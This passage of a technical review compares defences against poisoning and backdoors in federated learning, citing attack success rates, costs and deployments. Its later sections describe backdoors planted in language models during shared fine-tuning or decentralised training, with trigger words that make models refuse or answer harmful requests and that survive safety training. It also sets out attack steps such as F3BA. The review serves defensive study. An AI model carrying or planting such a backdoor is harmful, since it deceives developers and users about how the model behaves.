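In Panda and colleagues' own tests, SparseFed outperformed two older defences, trimmed mean and Bulyan, against relabelled images. Most other defences examine each client's update and try to discard or outvote the malicious ones, whereas SparseFed treats all clients alike.

### Averages that resist outliers

With trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Krum instead uses one client's whole update. If the server expects at most f malicious clients among n, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

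Suppose seven clients propose changes to one parameter, and the server allows for two attackers. The honest clients propose 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, and both attackers propose 0.90. The plain average is 0.40, about twice the honest average of 0.19. Trimmed mean drops two values at each end and gives 0.25. Krum picks 0.15, the value closest to its three nearest neighbours. This excludes the attackers, but also the honest client at 0.40, whose data may simply be unusual.

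Bulyan combines the two ideas by using Krum to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averaging the selected values closest to the median. According to *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), all three rules assume that honest clients are in the majority and hold similar data. Krum and Bulyan also need a limit on the number of attackers. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so with 20 clients it tolerates at most four.

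In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen tested Bulyan and several other defences with their F3BA attack. The attacker

1. finds the roughly 1% of parameters in each layer that matter least to the main task, judging by their values and latest changes;
2. flips the signs of some of these parameters so that the trigger produces a stronger response in each layer, and adjusts the trigger to strengthen the response further;
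3. trains the model on ordinary and triggered images to connect this response with the target label.

The attacker doesn't scale up its update, so the update is less conspicuous. Against Bulyan, Fang and Chen also had the attacker choose parameters with small values and small recent changes. The table gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent, after 100 rounds with 20 clients. Bulyan's settings allowed for four attackers throughout.

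| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 / 66.3 | 10.0 / 26.3 |
| 4 | 61.2 / 63.3 | 92.5 / 25.7 |
| 6 | 80.9 / 61.0 | 100 / 22.7 |
| 8 | 88.9 / 56.8 | 100 / 19.0 |

Bulyan failed with four attackers, a number it is supposed to tolerate. Its designers meant it to stop attacks that wreck the whole model, but an update can carry a backdoor without being an outlier. Fang and Chen still rate Bulyan among the more useful defences, because F3BA needed more rounds to defeat it than to defeat the others.

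### Filtering updates and adding noise

FLAME groups the clients' updates by direction and rejects those outside the main group. It then shrinks long updates to the median length, averages the remaining updates and adds random noise in proportion to that median. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes that most clients are honest and that honest clients' updates point in similar directions.

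The two benchmarks from 2025 give conflicting results on how well this works. In FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, FLAME was among the best defences against backdoors. *BackFed* found that it hardly worked on CIFAR-10. With a fixed patch as the trigger, FLAME rejected only 11.5% of malicious updates, and 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have been more accurate, since at least one in ten updates in the rounds measured was malicious.

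The timing of the attack may explain this. BackFed's attackers start after the model has converged, when honest updates no longer share a direction, so FLAME may have no clear main group to find. BackFed also picks ten of 100 clients at random in each round, whereas all clients take part in every round of FLPoison. Neither benchmark tests which difference matters.

### Voting on each parameter

Robust learning rate also treats each parameter separately, but based on how many clients agree on the direction of change. For each parameter, the server counts each client's increase as +1 and each decrease as −1, then adds these up. If the absolute value of the total is at least β, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it applies the average change in reverse.

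With ten clients and β = 4, eight votes for an increase and two against give a total of 6, so the server applies the average. A split of six to four gives 2, so the server moves the parameter the opposite way. SparseFed holds back a change that is too small, while robust learning rate reverses one that too few clients support. This is risky when clients hold different kinds of data, because honest clients then often disagree too.

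F3BA easily defeated this defence. Fang and Chen found that the share of reversed parameters stayed close to its level under plain averaging because the attack flips so few signs.

In *BackFed*, robust learning rate held a fixed-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 to an average success rate of 11% in the last 30 rounds of the attack. But the backdoor then had a lifespan of 97 rounds at the usual 50% threshold, so it must have become stronger again. The defence also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Without any attack, a model trained from scratch reached 28% with the defence and 75% with plain averaging.

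### Certifying individual predictions

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) aims to prove that a limited attack has not changed a particular prediction. In each round, the server averages the updates, scales the model's parameter vector down to length ρ if it is longer, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input.

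The proof compares the attacked model with the one that training would have produced without the attack. Suppose R equally strong attackers all act in one round, and m honest rounds follow. Let A be the strength of each attacker, which grows with its scaling factor, its share of poisoned examples and the size of the trigger. If ρ and σ stay constant, the statistical distance D between the noisy versions of the two models (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) satisfies

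D ≤ 2(RA)²cᵐ / σ², with c = 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the winning label gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, the attack cannot have changed the prediction as long as

D ≤ −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

For shares of 70% and 10%, this limit is 0.32. (The full method also allows for sampling error in the vote.)

Since c is below 1, every honest round shrinks the bound on D, whereas in SparseFed's bound an early disturbance can grow. But the shrinkage is weak unless the noise is heavy. When ρ is three times σ, c is 0.997, and 100 honest rounds reduce the bound by only about a quarter. At much higher ratios, c is practically 1 and further honest rounds make almost no difference.

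The guarantee also requires a convex loss function, one in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Xie and colleagues tested the method only on logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest the analysis could extend to repeated attacks, but the theorem covers only attackers who act once.

When Fang and Chen applied CRFL to neural networks with a noise level of σ = 0.001, the F3BA attack succeeded almost every time. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

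### Lockdown and LASA

Two other defences make sparsity part of a wider scheme. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the first, *Lockdown*, which lets each client train only a subset of the parameters. They had found that pruning, a standard way to remove backdoors from a finished model, worked badly after federated training. Reducing the attack success rate to about 30% meant removing so many parameters that accuracy fell by about 35 points. The parameters that carried the backdoor were hard to distinguish from the rest.

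Lockdown tries to keep them apart from the start:

1. The server gives every client the same random subset of parameters.
2. Each client trains only the parameters in its subset.
3. The client drops the smallest of these, and before its next round of training it adds the same number of others with the largest gradients on its own data.
4. The server averages the clients' changes and repeats the process.
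5. After the last round, the server sets every parameter that fewer than θ clients have in their final subsets to zero.

If θ is five and only two attackers keep a parameter, the server removes it. The server also divides the sum of the changes by the total number of clients, so a few attackers don't gain extra weight on parameters that nobody else sends. But the final step does nothing about a backdoor in parameters that many honest clients also use, which is how FTA is thought to get past SparseFed.

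With unevenly distributed data, Lockdown lowered the attack success rate by 83% and accuracy by 2.7%. Krum lowered them by 86.1% and 43.6%, and robust learning rate lowered them by 14.2% and 16.2%. Lockdown's trade-off was much better than either alternative's. The tests used actual backdoors, but Huang and colleagues, who ran them, also developed Lockdown.

Xu and colleagues tested LASA, their layer-by-layer defence, only against untargeted attacks, so they report no backdoor results. By default, the server drops the smallest 30% of entries from each client's update. It then filters out layers whose length or mix of signs is too many standard deviations from the median.

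Their results suggest that the sparse step contributes very little. These are average accuracies over three attacks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST:

| Filter | Without sparsification | With sparsification |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 77.87% | 77.01% |
| Signs only | 83.05% | 83.32% |
| Both (LASA) | 86.16% | 86.29% |

Sparsification alone gave 71.40%. Adding it to the two filters gained 0.13 points, which could be chance with only three repetitions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results with and without it are comparable, but keep it for theoretical reasons. The amount of sparsification also made little difference. In the paper's supplement, FEMNIST accuracy under one attack was 84.1% when the server dropped 10% of entries, 83.8% at 90% and 81.1% at 99%.

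They also tested SparseFed, which did about as well as plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under eight attacks was 53.7% with SparseFed and 53.1% with plain averaging. But their SparseFed settings were probably far too weak, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a properly tuned version would perform. In one attack, malicious clients sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, which for a model with a million parameters makes an update of length 500. A clipping limit of 5, like Panda and colleagues', would shrink that update a hundredfold, yet accuracy was about 44% with both SparseFed and plain averaging. Without an attack, the two differed by only 0.05 points, although SparseFed had lowered the accuracy of Panda and colleagues' model by at least three points.

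### Benchmarks under common conditions

*BackFed* reports results for 13 defences and FLPoison for 17, but none of them uses sparsification. Both benchmarks test clipping as a standalone defence, but clipping is only one part of SparseFed. So neither independent benchmark compares SparseFed or Lockdown with the main alternatives.

The table shows how the other defences performed on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The BackFed columns give attack success rates at the end of the attack for a fixed patch and for IBA, which fits its trigger to the model. The FLPoison columns give averages over seven attacks that relabel data or plant backdoors, for evenly and unevenly distributed data.

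| Defence | BackFed, fixed patch | BackFed, IBA | FLPoison, attack success | FLPoison, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58 | 100 | 58 | 64 |
| Clipping | 49 | 100 | 55 | 71 |
| Trimmed mean | 83 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Krum | 5 | 100 | 9 | 62 |
| Bulyan | – | – | 11 | 65 |
| FLAME | 84 | 100 | 18 | 68 |
| Robust learning rate | 11 | 61 | – | – |
| CRFL | – | – | 63 | 54 |

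Krum and Bulyan did best against ordinary backdoors, but they lose accuracy when clients hold different data. In one of FLPoison's settings with uneven data, Krum's average accuracy was 55%, compared with 70% for plain averaging. Krum also failed in BackFed when attackers each sent a single scaled-up update, and the attack's success rate was 76%. Those updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to choose one of them.

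Trimmed mean did worse than no defence in both benchmarks. In BackFed, however, the backdoor lasted only 20 rounds after the attack under trimmed mean, compared with 263 under plain averaging. The server's learning rate may explain part of this. BackFed sets it to 0.1 for methods that use one, and in its tests a lower rate made a backdoor slower to plant but more durable.

None of the defences reliably stopped IBA. On CIFAR-10, its trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. This confirms that part of a fitted trigger's success doesn't come from poisoned updates, so no filter on those updates can prevent it.

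### Secure aggregation

Sparsification has a clearer advantage when the server cannot see individual updates. Secure aggregation hides them by having each pair of clients agree on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 4:

| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
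|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 7 − 3 | 4.5 |
| B | −0.1 − 7 + 4 | −3.1 |
| C | 0.2 + 3 − 4 | −0.8 |
| Sum | | 0.6 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server can compute the correct sum but not any client's contribution. Practical protocols must also recover the sum when a client drops out partway through.

Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, FLAME and LASA all compare clients' updates, so in their usual form they don't work with this protocol. *BackFed* explicitly assumes that the server can see every update unencoded, so its rankings don't apply to systems with secure aggregation. Robust learning rate needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and Lockdown's last step needs only the number of clients that kept each parameter. Secure aggregation could compute these totals, but a dishonest client could then enter 100 votes instead of one unless it had to prove that its entry was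 valid.

Top-k selection works directly on the sum of the clients' updates. CRFL's clipping and noise do too, because CRFL clips the model after averaging. SparseFed's clipping, however, still depends on proofs of each update's length, which Panda and colleagues outlined but did not build.

### What the defences cost

Computing time on the server is rarely the main obstacle. In *BackFed*, combining the updates took 0.35 seconds with plain averaging and 0.44 with Krum. But Krum's computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, because it compares every pair of updates. That means 4,950 pairs for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000, whereas SparseFed ranks the entries of only one combined update. Most of CRFL's extra computation comes after training, when each prediction requires running up to 1,000 copies of the model.

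Most of these defences leave communication unchanged, because clients still send complete updates. Lockdown, however, cuts traffic in both directions by at least three quarters and produces a smaller model to run. The version of SparseFed that uses sketches also reduces communication.

All the defences need tuning. Krum and Bulyan need an estimate of the number of attackers, robust learning rate needs a voting threshold, and SparseFed needs k and a clipping limit. A poor choice can disable a defence. When Xu and colleagues doubled the range of sign patterns that LASA accepts, from 1.5 to 3 standard deviations, FEMNIST accuracy under one attack fell from 84% to 28%. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal that failure, but it usually would not reveal a setting that lets a backdoor through.

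## How serious is the threat in deployed systems?

In many experiments, the attacker sent 1% to 10% of the updates and often had a guaranteed place in every round. A real server usually picks clients at random, perhaps from millions of phones, so a typical attacker would take part much less often. Random selection offers less protection in a consortium of ten banks, or in open training runs for language models, where each participant supplies a large share of the updates in every round.

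### How many poisoned updates could an attacker send?

Suppose a system has a million phones, and the server picks 100 of them at random in each of 1,000 rounds. The server receives 100,000 updates. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the phones can expect to send 100 of those updates, or one every ten rounds on average.

| Phones the attacker controls | Share of all phones | Expected poisoned updates | Expected rounds with at least one |
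|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 634 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Nearly all 1,000 |

With 1,000 compromised phones, the attacker couldn't repeat the Neurotoxin attack as Zhang and colleagues tested it, where one of the ten clients in every round was malicious for at least 40 rounds. The chance of having a compromised phone in each of 40 given rounds is about 10⁻⁴¹. Neurotoxin also requires the attacker to have phones in two successive rounds, which would happen only about nine times in the whole run.

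Random selection of phones protects the model much better when the server also clips updates. Without clipping, model replacement can succeed with one late submission. The chance that the server picks at least one compromised phone in the last 50 rounds is over 99%. With a clipping limit of 3, each poisoned update can directly move the model by at most 0.03, and all 100 together by at most 3.

The threat also depends on whether training continues. Durability tests usually remove the attacker at a fixed round, but in a deployed system the server would keep picking a compromised phone every ten rounds or so, unless someone found and excluded those phones. If the operator stops training and releases the model, durability matters little for a backdoor inserted in the last few rounds.

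### The case that production systems are robust

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that production systems resist poisoning much better than the research literature had implied. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research. From surveys and discussions with specialists, the team concluded that an attacker who can only tamper with the data on phones might reach 0.1% of clients. They put the limit at 0.01% for an attacker who takes over the phones' software and can send any update. Earlier studies of attacks that try to ruin a model had typically assumed 20% to 50% of clients.

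Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25. The attacker would also have to break into each phone's operating system, avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with a frequently changing app. The researchers point out that someone with such access might prefer to make money from bank fraud or ransomware.

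But this cost depends on the number of phones, not their share of the total. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, while 0.1% of the million phones in the example would cost $25,000. A limit that is realistic for Gboard may be too low for a smaller system. The limits also assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts.

An attacker who only tampers with data never sees the model in training, because the phone uses a different version for its predictions. Controlling the phone's software lets an attacker see the current model, but only when the server picks one of the compromised phones. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and FTA all need this control.

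The experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated phones, with 25 to 50 in each round. All the attacks were untargeted, so none planted a backdoor. The table gives percentage accuracy under plain averaging. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Tampered data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
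| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different accuracy losses for FEMNIST, of about five points for tampered data and two for manipulated updates. With clipping or either of two more complex rules, accuracy fell by no more than about one point on any dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect a production system from untargeted attacks.

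The good scores for plain averaging are weak evidence that it is safe, because they record the highest accuracy the model reached at any point. The attacker who manipulates updates sends one so large that the model can't learn anything afterwards, so the scores seem to come largely from rounds before the server first picked a compromised client. An operator who saw accuracy collapse could return to an earlier version of the model, but a backdoor causes no collapse to alert them.

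Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked about half the time with 0.01% of clients compromised. At that share, random selection would pick a compromised client about once in 100 rounds. So the low shares of compromised clients in *Back to the Drawing Board* make a backdoor harder to plant, especially if the server clips updates, but don't rule it out.

For consortia of organisations such as banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 members that all take part in every round. They report that tampering with the data of the organisations' customers or patients had no effect on accuracy, even under plain averaging. They did not test an organisation that manipulates its own updates, because they consider this impractical. The members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software, and an intruder would have to stay in an organisation's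 systems for a long time. This is a judgement about incentives and security, and their experiments can't confirm it. If it is wrong, the attacker is in a strong position, since one bank in a consortium of ten sends a tenth of all updates. (The BVBench study's reason for doubting attacks on vertical systems was different, namely that a passive party may not know any labels.)

### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

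In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets. The attacks included Neurotoxin, model replacement, the split trigger, edge cases and A3FL. Two datasets contained images, two contained text and two contained tables, including one of hospital discharge records from Texas. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round and used plain averaging without any defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious.

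Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested each attack under two sets of conditions. Under "ideal" conditions, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under "practical" conditions, their data differed, slower devices trained for less time, and some updates never reached the server. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds so that one unusually successful round couldn't make an attack look effective.

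Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, while the split-trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin attacks did much worse. On shopping records, the split-trigger attack reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. Increasing the number of malicious clients didn't always help the attacker.

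Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat. They present their results only as curves and leave out details such as the triggers and the share of poisoned examples. They also implemented attacks meant to ruin the model but don't report results for them.

The comparison covers only part of the gap between research and practice. Both sets of conditions appear to use the same shares of malicious clients and the same random selection, so the difference between them comes from uneven data, slow devices and lost connections. Even the lowest share, 1%, is ten times the higher limit in *Back to the Drawing Board*. With ten clients per round, an attacker controlling 1% of all clients would send about 50 updates over the 500 rounds used for text and tables, and one controlling 10% would send about 500.

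They also exaggerate some of the attacker's difficulties. They calculate that the chance of attacking in five successive rounds is 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the clients each time. This is correct for one particular client, but an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has about a 13% chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them. They also rule out scaled-up updates because scaling can harm the main task. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results are unsurprising if they applied this rule to it.

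### Known deployments and incidents

This research repeatedly cites three deployments. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in Gboard, Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in such applications.

The available software has changed only a little since then. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, nine of them from industry. Only three of the 14 offer a rule such as Krum or Bulyan, and four of the nine industrial platforms offer secure aggregation. However, seven of those nine support differential privacy, which normally involves clipping updates and adding noise, so some operators may have a partial defence against backdoors without having chosen it as one. The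 list doesn't show which features a bank or phone company has switched on.

A search of research papers found no publicly confirmed case of a participant planting a backdoor in a deployed federated system. The search did not cover news reports, company disclosures or incident databases, or look for individual bank or hospital consortia beyond those named in the papers. Even a complete search might miss successful attacks, because backdoors are hard to notice. With secure aggregation, an operator who found a backdoor might not be able to tell who planted it.

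### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations that can't share their documents can still adapt a language model together. They usually leave the pretrained model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. One common adapter for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 17 million parameters, or 0.25% of the total. The participants average their adapters the same way phones average their updates.

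In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of backdoor on three models of about seven billion parameters. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. Under plain averaging, attacks meant to make Llama 2 respond negatively to prompts with a trigger worked between 44% and 92% of the time. Without the trigger, the model responded negatively at most 3% of the time. The defence FLAME, which filters updates by direction, made four of the five backdoors stronger.

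The results for jailbreaks, in which the model answers harmful requests, are harder to interpret. The poisoned Llama 2 answered 43% to 57% of such requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The attacks had weakened the model's safeguards in general, so these results are weak evidence of a backdoor.

The FedGraph defence looks for groups of clients whose updates are unusually similar. It removed most of these backdoors, but one jailbreak attack still succeeded 21% of the time, although the abstract claims success rates consistently below 10%. The defence also needs to see individual updates, and it may miss a lone attacker because no other client would be sending similar malicious updates.

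A backdoor can also spread without a central server. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, connected 16 participants in a network where each averaged its adapter with its neighbours'. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". By the end, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average, depending on the model and data, although they never trained on poisoned examples. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant looked normal for about twelve rounds, then went on to refuse 78% of triggered requests.

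Their defence lowered the neighbours' average to at most 2.2%. Each participant tests the adapters it receives by showing them an example of a refusal and measuring how readily they copy it. Participants who received the same adapter then vote on whether to reject it. This test works on backdoors that cause refusals, the only kind the study considers, and other kinds would need a different test.

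An attacker may not need to control a participant. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied ten honest clients that unknowingly train on poisoned examples from public or crowdsourced data. One trigger was the word "Firstly". On two seven-billion-parameter models, the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time when 10% of every client's data was poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% was poisoned.

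The backdoor worked more often when the poisoned data was spread across more clients. When one client in ten had poisoned data, making up 10% of its examples, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients it worked just over 60% of the time, even though 4% of all the data was then poisoned, twice as much as in the evenly spread test. Zhao, Hu and Liu call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but in their own tests the filters Krum and FreqFed kept the success rate close to zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and failed only once most clients had it. The attack avoids the cost of taking over phones, because the attacker only has to publish the data and wait for clients to use it.

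These studies tested filters, not sparsification. They also used few participants, so even one attacker was 6% to 10% of the total. That would be far too high for a phone keyboard but is plausible for a group of companies or hospitals. (*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers a dishonest server instead, which no defence run by the server can stop.)

### Open training runs with compressed updates

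Some groups now train large language models over the internet with volunteers or paid participants. The largest such run that *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone with the necessary hardware could join through a blockchain without approval. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

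The participants exchanged sparsified updates using SparseLoCo, a method introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). In each round, a participant

1. trains its copy of the model for 30 steps and computes the change;
2. adds the change to its store of unsent entries, after shrinking the store by 5%;
3. divides the result into blocks of 4,096 entries and keeps the 64 largest in each, a drop rate of 98.4%;
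4. rounds these values to two bits each and uploads them, keeping the difference in its store.

Every participant then averages the selected uploads and applies the result. Together, sparsification and rounding make the uploads more than 146 times smaller.

This method uses top-k sparsification with error feedback, but participants choose their own entries, and it does not filter the combined update the way SparseFed does. However, the method divides by the total number of participants, so an attacker gains no extra weight on entries that others leave out.

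The attacker would have other advantages over an attacker with compromised phones. An average round has 17 contributors, so each supplies about 6% of the combined update, and a participant with good scores can contribute round after round. All participants can also see the uploads, which would make Neurotoxin easier to use than on phones. But each participant needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost far more than a $25 phone.

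The run screened updates with Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss on a small sample of text falls. It also checks whether the participant trained on its assigned data, and it ranks participants over time. Before averaging, the system rescales each update relative to the median length so that no participant can dominate a round with a very large one.

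These checks should catch participants who send noise, copy others or try model replacement with a huge update. They are less suited to catching backdoors, because the validator's sample, like any ordinary test set, is unlikely to contain the trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that malicious participants the screening misses remain a risk.

*Covenant-72B* reports no backdoor tests, and two searches of research papers found none for other open training runs with top-k updates. The compression is no reason to assume these runs are safe, because nobody has measured whether it weakens a backdoor, helps it or has no effect.

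The closest experiment divided the work differently from federated learning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four consecutive groups of layers, each held by a different participant. The attacker held the second group and saw neither the text nor the model's answers. It had already prepared backdoored weights for its layers, and every 25 training steps it added to those layers a tenth of the difference between the backdoored and original weights. When a harmful request contained the word "SUDO", the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%.

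Further safety training didn't remove this backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. Safety training did erase the backdoor when the attacker added the whole difference at the start. Developers usually fine-tune a model after an open training run, as the Covenant team did, so a backdoor would have to survive that stage. This result suggests that it could, at least in a small model whose attacker never has to get an update past other participants.
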